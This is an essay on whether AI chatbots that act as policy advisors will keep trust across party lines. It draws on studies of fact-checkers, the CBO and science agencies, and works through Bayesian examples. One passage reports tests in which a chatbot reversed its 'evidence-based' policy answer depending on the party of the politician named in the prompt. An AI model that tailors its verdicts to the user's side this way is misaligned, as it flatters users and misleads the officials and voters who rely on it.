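# Will AI policy advisors be trusted across party lines? Evidence from fact-checkers, budget scorekeepers and scientific agencies

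## AI policy advisors and the argument from neutral arbiters

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that voters, legislators or officials consult on what a policy would do or which policy to choose. Most are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, though some governments have built their own systems. Suppose that two members of Congress from opposing parties ask the same chatbot what a tax bill will cost, and both get the answer that it will add about $2.5 trillion to the deficit over ten years. The bill's opponent uses the figure in a speech. Its sponsor, who has promised voters that the bill will pay for itself, has to doubt either that promise or the chatbot's estimate.

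In May 2025, the Republican-controlled House Rules Committee celebrated the party's "One Big Beautiful Bill" on X as the largest deficit reduction in nearly 30 years. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Gives Incredibly Harsh Analysis* reports that Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, replied to a comment there that the bill would probably raise the deficit by $2.3 trillion to $3.1 trillion over ten years because its tax cuts outweighed its spending cuts. Latin Times reported a Grok answer that also contradicted the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, who had told reporters that the bill added nothing to the deficit and saved $1.6 trillion.

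Grok's figures came from human forecasters, including the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a private group that campaigns for lower deficits. So a Republican who had already stopped believing the CBO had little new reason to believe Grok.

The CBO is a neutral arbiter, a person or body whose role is to settle factual questions for parties who disagree, without taking a side. Fact-checkers, statistical offices and scientific agencies have much the same role. An arbiter's published answer to a disputed question is a verdict, which is unwelcome when it contradicts what a person or party believes or wants others to believe. People on X were using Grok as an arbiter of the federal budget, though nobody had appointed it to that role.

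### Who asks AI systems about policy

Chatbot use is already common in Congress. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. Much of the use they described is office work, such as speeches, news releases and constituent mail, but some is closer to advice. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. Mike Flood, a Republican representative from Nebraska, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes while he was working on a bipartisan housing bill. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, looks up demographic information with ChatGPT. In South Dakota, state legislators have no full-time staff, so a chatbot may be the closest substitute they have for a research department. Amber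 Hulse, a Republican state senator there, uses AI for policy research and for writing legislation.

Both chambers of Congress have cleared chatbots for official work. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* prints the Senate's March 2026 approval, which lists "conducting research and analysis" among the things Microsoft's Copilot can help with. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices may not use the more advanced AI tools at the center of the AI safety debate. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* describes a September 2024 House policy that generally allows AI for internal matters involving no sensitive information and no major decision-making. It is hard to separate consulting a chatbot about a bill from deciding with its help, and nobody The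 Washington Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining a staffer for breaking its AI rules.

Ministers and civil servants also consult chatbots, though outsiders can see less of this use. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that when the group filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. In Britain, a similar request by *New Scientist* produced a short list of questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. British officials also had their own chatbot, Redbox, with more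 than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. The government began to wind it down that autumn as commercial products replaced it. Another British tool, Parlex, searches parliamentary records and, according to DSIT, the science and technology ministry, synthesizes the results for policy officials.

The most formal arrangement is in the United Arab Emirates, where the cabinet approved a system of 32 specialized AI advisors in September 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). The advisors use an approved set of sources to assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet, then present recommendations. The Emirates have no political parties, so the system can't test trust across party lines, but it does show how large a role a government can give AI while still describing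 it as an advisor. In January 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that AI may inform a decision but people must keep the authority to make it (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Albania's "AI minister", Diella, which its government presented as a system for handling public procurement, comes closer to having that authority.

### Trust, trustworthiness, legitimacy and perceived slant

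People often mean different things by "trust" when they argue about whether the public will trust AI. Here it means willingness to rely on a source's verdicts without checking them. Trust comes in degrees and can vary by subject. Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, trusts Claude in this sense for some questions and not for others. He consulted it about wind and solar capacity during a hearing with the energy secretary, and *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) reports his view that it is very useful for data but that one has to be careful with its analysis.

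Trustworthiness is how accurate and even-handed a source is, whether or not people trust it. Half the public might distrust a forecasting office because it once published a damaging estimate of a popular bill, even though its estimates are close to the actual costs and its errors favor neither party. People can also trust a source that doesn't deserve it, such as a chatbot that understates the cost of every new spending program by a fifth but writes so fluently that nobody in either party thinks to check.

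Accuracy tests help show whether AI advisors deserve trust, not whether voters trust them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

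A chatbot that tells each party the evidence is on its side would be worse than one that misleads everyone in the same direction. AlgorithmWatch ran small-scale tests with prompts of the kind officials might write, asking for an "evidence-based" answer that acknowledged uncertainties. One prompt named the politician whom the official was addressing. When the testers changed that politician from a member of the SPD, Germany's main center-left party, to a member of the center-right CDU, the chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Similar changes to other prompts produced no such effect, but a system that consistently behaved this way might well be popular with both parties. High trust across party lines is therefore a poor goal unless both sides trust the source because it is accurate and even-handed.

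An arbiter has legitimacy when people accept its right to give verdicts, which they can do even when they dislike a particular verdict. The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of Congress with a professional staff, officially estimates how tax bills will affect federal revenue. A senator can think the JCT's estimate of her bill is badly wrong and still redesign the bill around it, because she accepts the JCT's right to provide the official estimate. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members, also estimates the revenue effects of tax changes, but those figures have no official standing for budget purposes, according to its *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026). A chatbot's figure has no official standing either. Members of Congress may trust the figure a great deal, but a member who dislikes it can ignore it without procedural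 consequences.

Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in a source's answers, whether or not it is there. Developers can try to reduce it directly. For example, the version of Copilot that House offices use refuses when an aide asks it to criticize a party or politician. This prevents one kind of answer that would look partisan, but it doesn't prevent estimates that embarrass one side.

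The partisan gap is the difference between the shares of each party's supporters who trust a source. If 70% of one party's supporters trust a chatbot and 30% of the other's do, the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap means little without the overall level of trust, because a source that almost nobody trusts also has a small gap.

### What it will cost and whether it is worth it

Neutral arbiters mostly confine themselves to factual questions, such as how much a bill will cost, whose answers do not depend on what anyone wants. Whether the bill is worth the cost is a value question. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree because one cares more about lower taxes now and the other about debt later. An arbiter that answers the value question takes a side, even if its numbers are correct.

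In practice the boundary is less clear, because cost estimates depend on conventions. If a bill extends a tax cut that is about to expire, the extension costs a great deal compared with the law as written, under which taxes go up next year, but nothing compared with the taxes people pay today. Both calculations can be correct, and the result depends mostly on the choice of starting point. The argument over the 2025 bill was partly of this kind. A bill can save $1.6 trillion in spending and still raise the deficit if its tax cuts are larger, so Leavitt's savings figure and Grok's deficit figure could both have been right. Her claim that the bill added nothing to the deficit was harder to reconcile with Grok's answer.

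King's distinction between data and analysis is useful here. Anyone can look up installed wind capacity. The ten-year cost of a tax bill is also a factual matter, but estimating it takes a model and assumptions, and a partisan who dislikes the estimate can nearly always find an assumption to attack without being unreasonable.

AI advisors are more likely than a budget office to be drawn into value judgments. A budget office's mandate excludes some questions, whereas users can ask a chatbot anything. The Emirati advisors estimate impacts and make recommendations in the same process, and a recommendation requires some view of what matters. To answer the German test prompt, the system had to say which position the evidence "most strongly supports", which sounds like a factual question but requires weighing one goal against another. AlgorithmWatch also lists a tendency of chatbots to present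 institutional assumptions as neutral facts, which an official would not catch by checking the numbers in an answer.

### The argument

The case for expecting AI advisors to divide the public as some arbiters have done goes like this:

1. Trust in neutral arbiters has divided by party after they gave unwelcome verdicts.
2. The causes of that division also apply to AI policy advisors.
3. So trust in AI policy advisors will divide by party.
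4. Designers can change some of the causes, and so can make the division smaller than it would otherwise be.

The historical premise rests mostly on evidence from the United States, where two large parties make a division easy to see, and a sequence of events is not enough to establish it. If Republicans stopped trusting an arbiter after it criticized a Republican bill, they may have judged the evidence by whether its conclusion suited their side (motivated reasoning). They may have revised their opinion of the source because its verdict did not fit what they already believed (source updating), which can be sensible if those beliefs are well founded. Party leaders may have told them whom to distrust (an elite cue). Or the arbiter may really have been slanted. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Making an arbiter more accurate will help if people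 left because of its errors, but will do very little if they left because their leaders told them to.

The premise most open to doubt is that the same causes apply to AI. In its favor, a chatbot that answers factual questions about policy will give unwelcome verdicts, if only by repeating the CBO's, and politicians can attack it as easily as a budget office. But a budget office publishes one number for everybody, while a chatbot answers each user privately and may answer them differently. People who lose faith in one chatbot can also switch to another, which they cannot do with the JCT. And people use chatbots for many tasks that don't involve disputed facts. Sydney Broome, press secretary to a Democratic representative from Louisiana, told The Washington Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. People who benefit in this way may keep using a chatbot after they stop believing what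 it tells them about taxes, in which case usage figures would not show the loss of trust.

The prediction also depends on timing. Finnveden's *Project ideas*, a list of proposals for improving how people reason with the help of AI, describes a "veil of ignorance": on many disputed questions, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favor. Until they find out, people with opposing views might agree that certain methods are reliable and deserve weight. Afterwards, those who dislike the answers have an incentive to deny that the methods work. If Finnveden is right, trust is worth more when it is established before the answers are known. It is probably too late for that on the cost of tax cuts, since Grok was already contradicting the White House in 2025. But on questions that no human arbiter has answered yet, people may still not know which side AI will favor.

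The argument's last step is the hopeful claim that design can address some causes of partisan distrust. Designers could change the answers, for example by stating the assumptions behind an estimate, and could also change the institutions around the system. One possible change is cross-party approval, a rule that accepts an answer only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Party leaders will remain free to attack a verdict whatever the designers do.

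The main weakness of the analogy is how people choose the cases. Arbiters that lost a party's trust did so publicly, and people remember them. If twenty bodies each angered one party with their verdicts, and four of them lost that party's trust, someone who studied only those four would find an unwelcome verdict before every loss. They would conclude that such verdicts destroy trust, even though the other sixteen bodies kept it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a full list of arbiters from which to calculate the real ones.

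Congress still uses the JCT's estimates as its official ones, and CRS is expanding its work on taxes with two models whose code anyone can inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, analyze legislative data for CRS. Continued use does not prove trust, and these bodies may have avoided a collapse in trust simply because few voters have heard of them. If so, a chatbot that answers the public on X would lack that protection, since its exposure is more like a fact-checker's. An AI system inside CRS, serving legislators and their staff, might have a better chance of being trusted.

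## Why an unwelcome verdict divides an audience

An unwelcome verdict can reduce trust in an arbiter through source updating, motivated reasoning or elite cues. People may also suspect an arbiter from the start because the out-party, the party they oppose, controls it. Of these four causes, only motivated reasoning has to involve a mistake. The others can be sensible responses for people who cannot check the arbiter's work.

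### Source updating

Most people would conclude that a thermometer reading 90°F on a snowy day is probably broken without checking a second one, and they can judge news outlets and arbiters in the same way. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models a consumer who is unsure how good a source is and rates it more highly when its reports fit what she already expected. Firms that want a reputation for quality respond by slanting their reports toward their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's plain-language account of the work, adds that such a firm will hesitate to report evidence its audience would dislike, even when it believes the evidence. A newspaper can pick its audience, but a neutral arbiter has two audiences with opposite expectations, so almost any clear verdict will make it look worse to one of them.

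Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows how much worse. Take two voters, Lena on the left and Ray on the right, and a claim that suits the left, such as that a tax cut will add to the deficit. Lena thinks the claim true with probability 0.8 and Ray with probability 0.2. They agree completely about the arbiter. Both give it:

- a 0.8 probability of being honest, in which case its verdict is right 90% of the time;
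- a 0.1 probability of leaning left, in which case it finds for the left 90% of the time, whatever the truth;
- a 0.1 probability of leaning right, in which case it finds for the right 90% of the time, whatever the truth.

The arbiter now finds that the claim is true. Each voter must estimate how likely each kind of arbiter was to reach that verdict. The voters agree that the probability is 0.9 for an arbiter that leans left and 0.1 for one that leans right, because those arbiters' verdicts don't depend on the truth. They disagree about the honest arbiter, which could have reached this verdict by judging a true claim correctly or a false one incorrectly.

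- Lena: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Ray: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

We multiply each of these chances by the starting probability of that kind of arbiter, then divide the honest arbiter's result by the total to get each voter's new belief that the arbiter is honest.

| | Lena | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592 | 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208 |
| Leans left | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 |
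| Leans right | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 |
| Total | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| New belief that the arbiter is honest | 0.592 / 0.692 = 0.86 | 0.208 / 0.308 = 0.68 |

Ray trusted the arbiter, and its unwelcome verdict makes him trust it somewhat less but also makes him more likely to believe the claim. The arbiter had a 0.82 chance of issuing this verdict if the claim was true and a 0.18 chance if it was false, so the probability Ray gives the claim rises from 0.20 to 0.53.

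Now suppose the arbiter rules on three separate questions, say a tax cut, a minimum wage and a gun law. Lena and Ray hold the same priors (beliefs before the evidence) on each, and all three verdicts suit the left. The chance that each kind of arbiter would give all three verdicts is the cube of its chance of giving one.

- Lena: honest 0.8 × 0.74³ = 0.3242, leans left 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, leans right 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001. Her belief in the arbiter's honesty is 0.3242 / 0.3972 = 0.82.
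- Ray: honest 0.8 × 0.26³ = 0.0141, with the other two figures the same. His belief is 0.0141 / 0.0871 = 0.16.

Ray's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.68 after the first verdict, 0.40 after the second and 0.16 after the third. Lena's rises from 0.80 to 0.86, then slips to 0.84 and 0.82, because she expected an honest arbiter to find against her side about a quarter of the time, and a run of agreeable verdicts starts to look suspicious even to her. By the third verdict, Ray is learning very little. It moves him only from 0.20 to 0.28 on the question it addresses, whereas the first moved him from 0.20 to 0.53.

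Neither of them has reasoned badly, and the arbiter may have done nothing wrong either. If all three claims were true, an honest arbiter had a 73% chance of giving exactly these verdicts. It can lose half its audience because the truth favored the same side three times. An arbiter that really leaned left would have lost Ray by the same steps, and deserved to, but Ray can't tell which kind of arbiter he is dealing with.

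*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reviews the literature and finds that the same evidence can make rational people disagree more, which economists used to doubt. In the existing models, this requires people to be uncertain about something besides the question they disagree on. Lena and Ray are also uncertain about the arbiter's honesty. After the first verdict, they disagree less than before about the tax cut but more about whether to believe the arbiter.

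### The value of a mixed record

If one of the three verdicts suited the right instead, Lena would give an honest arbiter a 0.26 chance of producing that verdict, and Ray would give it a 0.74 chance.

- Lena: honest 0.8 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.1139, leans left 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0081, leans right 0.1 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.0009. Her belief in honesty is 0.1139 / 0.1229 = 0.93.
- Ray: honest 0.8 × 0.26² × 0.74 = 0.0400, with the other two figures the same. His belief is 0.0400 / 0.0490 = 0.82.

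Two of the three verdicts still went against Ray, yet he trusts the arbiter slightly more than he did at the start. The one verdict for his side outweighs the other two because a left-leaning arbiter would have given it only a tenth of the time. If it comes last, it raises his trust from 0.40 to 0.82. The order of the verdicts doesn't affect his final level of trust if he reads all three, but someone whose trust has fallen to 0.40 may well stop reading before the third.

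An arbiter can't simply decide to have a mixed record. If the evidence favors the left on all three questions, a verdict for the right is false, and an arbiter that gave one to look balanced and gain trust would become less trustworthy. It does have some choice over which questions to take up, and could include some where the evidence favors the right. This works less well if Ray learns that the arbiter picks its questions to even out the totals, since a left-leaning arbiter could do that too.

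Independent proof would also help. If Lena and Ray both learned for certain that the first verdict was correct, both would put the arbiter's honesty at 0.88, whatever they had believed about the claim. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant where consumers get independent evidence of the truth. But many policy verdicts are never clearly confirmed or refuted. The deficit in ten years, for example, will depend on wars, recessions and later laws as well as on the tax cut.

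### Where the priors come from

The derivation takes Ray's 0.2 and Lena's 0.8 as given, so a critic could reply that it leaves out the real cause of their disagreement. Perhaps Ray believes that the tax cut will pay for itself because he wants it to. If so, motivated reasoning distorted his belief before the arbiter published anything, and updating by Bayes' rule only carried that distortion into his later beliefs.

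This could well be true of many voters, and it would be hard to disprove. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that a bias confined to people's priors is nearly impossible to detect by experiment, because it produces the same updating as an honest difference of opinion. But priors can also differ because people have lived through different things or read different newspapers. Ray would lose trust at the same rate in either case, and the arbiter would face the same problem.

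A small bias can also produce a large division in trust. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model people who judge each source by how closely its reports agree with their own reasoning over many questions. These people know their reasoning is noisy but wrongly assume it is free of political bias. In the simplest version, a person knows how accurate her reasoning is and does not track which answer each party prefers. She estimates a source's accuracy by dividing the correlation between its reports and her conclusions by the accuracy of her reasoning.

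An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a voter's reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative position. If a neutral source's reports have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, their correlation with her reasoning is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She divides by 0.1 to estimate the source's accuracy and gets 0.9, which is right. A conservative source's reports have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.7 with the conservative position, so their correlation with her reasoning is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.095. She therefore rates that source's accuracy at 0.95 and prefers it to the more accurate neutral source. A voter with the opposite bias, a correlation of −0.05 with the conservative position, would rate the same conservative source at 0.25.

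The bias matters so much because the voter's own reasoning is so weak. If her reasoning had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and the same small bias, she would rate the conservative source at 0.67 and the neutral one much higher. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that showing people more diverse sources may not narrow the division, since they judge the new sources by the same faulty standard.

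Little and Nunnari are less worried about biased priors because they expect people with different motives to converge eventually as information accumulates. That is reasonable if the bias affects only people's starting beliefs. In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, the bias affects every new judgment, and people have to work out whom to believe as they go, so more information may not bring them together. The critic may therefore be right about where the disagreement began, but source updating can still account for most of its eventual size.

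### Motivated reasoning

Someone who reasons toward the conclusion they want and someone who updates honestly from a strong prior belief will both distrust an unwelcome verdict. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a message from which an honest reasoner would learn nothing about its source.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers on subjects such as crime, upward mobility and gun laws. For each question, participants gave the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Since they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message gave them any reason to think one source more likely than the other. Yet they rated messages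 that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that suited the other party. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics, was larger among stronger partisans, and recurred when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later.

Source updating predicts a gap of zero in this experiment, so Thaler's result is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the effect is moderate. In the worked example, Ray would put the arbiter's honesty at 0.86 after one welcome verdict and 0.68 after one unwelcome one, a gap of 18 points without any motivated reasoning. The example's numbers are invented, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that motivated reasoning need not have a larger effect than source updating.

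Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) reported the best-known experiment on accusations of bias in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*. They showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, much of it about how far Israel was responsible. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 as fair. Each side thought the programs favored the other, with pro-Israeli students giving an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Neutral students gave an average of 3.8.

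Vallone and colleagues identified two mechanisms behind these ratings. One is close to source updating. Two people can agree that a report was evenly balanced and both object to it, because each believes that the facts overwhelmingly favor one side and that a fair report would have reflected this. Lee Ross later told The Washington Post that anyone who calls the world gray looks biased to people who are sure it is black or sure it is white.

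The other mechanism is harder to defend as good reasoning. The two groups watched the same tape but reported different content. Pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favorable and 26% unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Vallone and colleagues could not tell whether the students had noticed different things or remembered them differently. But after they adjusted for what each student thought the programs contained, the two groups still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair, so both mechanisms seem to have contributed.

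The misremembering hurts an arbiter because a mixed record protects it only if people count the verdicts correctly. If Ray forgets the one verdict that went his way, his trust is 0.40 instead of 0.82. Claiming to be neutral may even make things worse. According to The Washington Post, the effect seems to apply only to sources that strive for balance, and openly biased ones draw fewer accusations.

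The studies that Vallone and colleagues ran before their Beirut experiment are somewhat reassuring. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said that the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, when few participants still had strong feelings about it, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. In the Beirut experiment, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. So the complaints an arbiter hears probably come from the most engaged part of its audience, which may be unrepresentative.

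Little and Nunnari's experiments suggest that motivated reasoning also depends on whether people have to argue a side. An honest reasoner should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real ballot propositions, each with endorsements from politicians and a reason for or against it, and varied the order of the endorsements and reasons. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsements should have had more effect when they came first, but they did not. In another experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Being assigned to argue for it rather than against it raised their stated support by about 7% when they learned their side after reading the evidence, and by nearly 12% when they knew it beforehand. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that politicians and activists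 may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

It is unclear whether greater cognitive ability helps people judge unwelcome verdicts fairly. *Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to an unbiased benchmark. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) finds more motivated reasoning on complex topics, and that higher cognitive ability sometimes amplifies it. The ten-year cost of a tax bill is a complex topic by most standards. The same paper finds weaker motivated reasoning among people who trust institutions more. This is only a correlation, but if distrust does increase motivated reasoning, an arbiter that has lost a party's trust will find it harder to regain.

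### Elite cues

Most voters never read a cost estimate but may hear a senator they like dismiss it. Following that cue can be reasonable, since a politician who shares their aims and knows the subject may be a good judge of which forecasters to believe. In Little and Nunnari's party experiment, an endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason to support the proposition, though the researchers found no sign that the endorsement distorted how people read the reasons.

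Cues also change the effect of later verdicts. Suppose that before the arbiter has published anything, Ray's party leaders persuade him to lower his belief that it is honest from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise his belief that it leans left from 0.1 to 0.4. A single unwelcome verdict then lowers his trust to 0.26. The mixed record leaves his trust at 0.43, instead of the 0.82 it would have been without the cues. A leader who attacks early can therefore remove much of the protection that a mixed record would have given the arbiter.

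There is some evidence that neutral information can weaken the effect of a party cue if it arrives first. In *Preempting polarization*, Kashner and Stalinski (2024) showed 851 Republicans videos of the arguments for and against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not favor some content over other content. They also told them that Republicans opposed the rule and Democrats supported it, and randomized whether the arguments or the party positions came first. Those who saw the arguments first gave 21.6% of a small bonus to a charity that campaigns for net neutrality, compared with 14.7% among those who learned the party positions first. Among 841 Democrats, the order made no significant difference to donations.

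The Republican result seems to conflict with Little and Nunnari's finding that order did not matter. This may be because Kashner and Stalinski made participants write at least 20 words explaining which argument had convinced them, which is closer to arguing than to reading. Participants may also have wanted to stay consistent with what they had written. In either case, publishing a verdict before the politicians speak may not be enough if nobody has to think about it.

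If elite cues are the cause, trust should fall soon after leaders speak, even without a new verdict, and mainly among their own supporters. It should fall first among people who follow politics closely, who then pass the message on. In New Hampshire, the partisan gap in trust in agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grew from 10 to 64 points between March and July 2020, after Donald Trump had turned against the CDC. Hamilton and Safford (2021), in *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies*, attributed this growth to elite cues because trust fell quickly and mainly among Trump's supporters.

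### Control by the out-party

Politicians appoint the heads of many public arbiters and set their budgets. Ray might trust a statistical office while his own party runs the government and doubt it when Lena's party takes over, even if the office has published nothing in between. His change of mind is sensible if the new appointees can change the verdicts, but less so if the same staff keep using the same methods.

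Party control of the office affects trust by changing the probabilities people start with. Suppose that once Lena's party is in charge, Ray gives the office a 0.6 probability of being honest, 0.3 of leaning left and 0.1 of leaning right. A verdict that suits the left lowers his trust to 0.36, but one that suits the right raises it to 0.79, because an office under the left's control had little reason to give that verdict unless it was honest. Verdicts that embarrass the party in power are the most useful for winning over its opponents.

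If people distrust an institution because the other party controls it, a change of government should raise trust among one party's supporters and lower it among the other's. But the other party's control can't explain distrust of private fact-checkers, or the fall in Republicans' trust in the CDC in 2020, when a Republican was president.

### Telling the causes apart

The effect of an unwelcome verdict is easy to confuse with the effect of party leaders' attacks on the arbiter, because leaders attack mostly after unwelcome verdicts. A survey taken a month later will show lower trust whether people reacted to the verdict or to the attack. Cases in which leaders attacked without a new verdict, or ignored an unwelcome one, are much more informative.

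| Cause | Observation that would favor it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Source updating | Trust falls further with each verdict against a side, and recovers after a verdict in its favor | Verdicts for a side do nothing to restore its trust |
| Motivated reasoning | People distrust unwelcome messages that carry no information about the source, or remember a balanced record as hostile | People with the same priors and the same evidence trust the source equally, whichever side they want to win |
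| Elite cue | Trust falls among one party's supporters soon after its leaders attack, with no new verdict | Trust falls just as far when leaders say nothing |
| Control by the out-party | The parties' levels of trust swap when control of the arbiter changes hands | Trust falls among supporters of the party in control |

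## Fact-checkers and verdicts that fall mostly on one side

A fact-checker takes a claim that a politician or social media user has already made, compares it with the evidence and publishes a rating. PolitiFact, a well-established American site, has six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". Snopes, another large site, also uses labels such as "miscaptioned" and "scam". Checking is slow, and staff must choose from far more claims than they can cover. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) how checkers prioritize claims that seem harmful, urgent or likely to spread. The published ratings are therefore not a random sample of what politicians say, though people who argue about bias often count them as if they were.

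### What the parties think of fact-checkers

In 2019, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that fact-checkers tend to favor one side (Walker and Gottfried 2019). Members of both parties were less likely to call fact-checkers one-sided than news organizations in general, which 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats considered one-sided. But the gap between the parties was wider for fact-checkers, whose job is to be neutral, at 41 points compared with 32 for news organizations.

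For *Social Media and Free Speech* (2025), YouGov asked 1,156 American adults how serious various problems were on social media platforms. Seventy percent of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said political bias among fact-checkers was a very or somewhat serious problem. This 13-point gap isn't comparable to the earlier 41-point gap because the questions were different. A Democrat who trusts PolitiFact can still think biased checking is a serious problem, perhaps with a checker in mind that favors Republicans. YouGov's survey also began the day after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly accused fact-checkers of bias, which may have raised the figures for both parties.

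Most Republicans still accept fact-checking in principle. In the same month, David Rand and Cameron Martel of MIT reported a survey of nearly 1,000 Americans in The Hill's *We need content moderation*. Among Republicans, 63% supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false, and only 11% wanted platforms to leave the judging entirely to users. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,000 participants in which Republicans considered expert panels less legitimate than Democrats did, but more legitimate than a basic panel of ordinary users.

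The survey questions described the checkers as independent, and someone can want independent fact-checkers to label false posts while believing that PolitiFact isn't independent. The answers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that fact-checkers can stay legitimate after losing people's trust.

### Believing a verdict and trusting its source

Polls can't show whether the verdicts themselves cause the distrust. To test that, researchers have to show people a verdict and then ask what they think of whoever issued it.

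*The fact-checking dilemma* (Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura, 2025) tested how verdicts affect people's ratings of a fact-checker. The experiment involved 5,757 people during Argentina's 2021 midterm election and used verdicts from Chequeado, the country's leading fact-checker. The news site Infobae had twice tweeted, in identical words, that the country had had the highest number of daily COVID-19 cases the day before. The tweet was false on October 2, 2020 and true on May 20, 2021, so the researchers could show people a real "true" or "false" verdict on the same sentence without deceiving anyone. The claim embarrassed the government, so "true" was the welcome verdict for opposition supporters and "false" for government supporters. A control group rated Chequeado before seeing any verdict, and the others rated it afterwards.

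People rated Chequeado's quality more highly after both welcome and unwelcome verdicts. This is more encouraging for arbiters than the earlier example of Lena and Ray, in which a single unwelcome verdict lowered Ray's trust. But welcome verdicts also made people think Chequeado was closer to their own politics, while unwelcome verdicts had no significant effect on where they placed it. A verdict for the opposition would therefore raise Chequeado's ratings among supporters of both sides, but also lead opposition supporters to think it leaned their way.

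*Doubt the Messenger* (Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura, 2022), an earlier draft of the same study, gave a gloomier reading. It compared the two kinds of verdict with each other and found that Chequeado had a worse reputation after an unwelcome verdict than after a welcome one. People also placed it further from their own views after an unwelcome verdict, though this difference was significant only among government supporters. The two readings are compatible if both kinds of verdict help a checker but welcome ones help it more. In that case, a checker whose verdicts kept suiting one side could gain trust from both sides while the partisan gap grew, because that side's trust would rise faster.

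Chequeado also had two advantages that American fact-checkers lacked in 2016. Survey respondents placed it very near the political center, and their own politics affected where they placed it less than where they placed newspapers. The disputed claim was about one day's case count, on which few people would have had a firm opinion.

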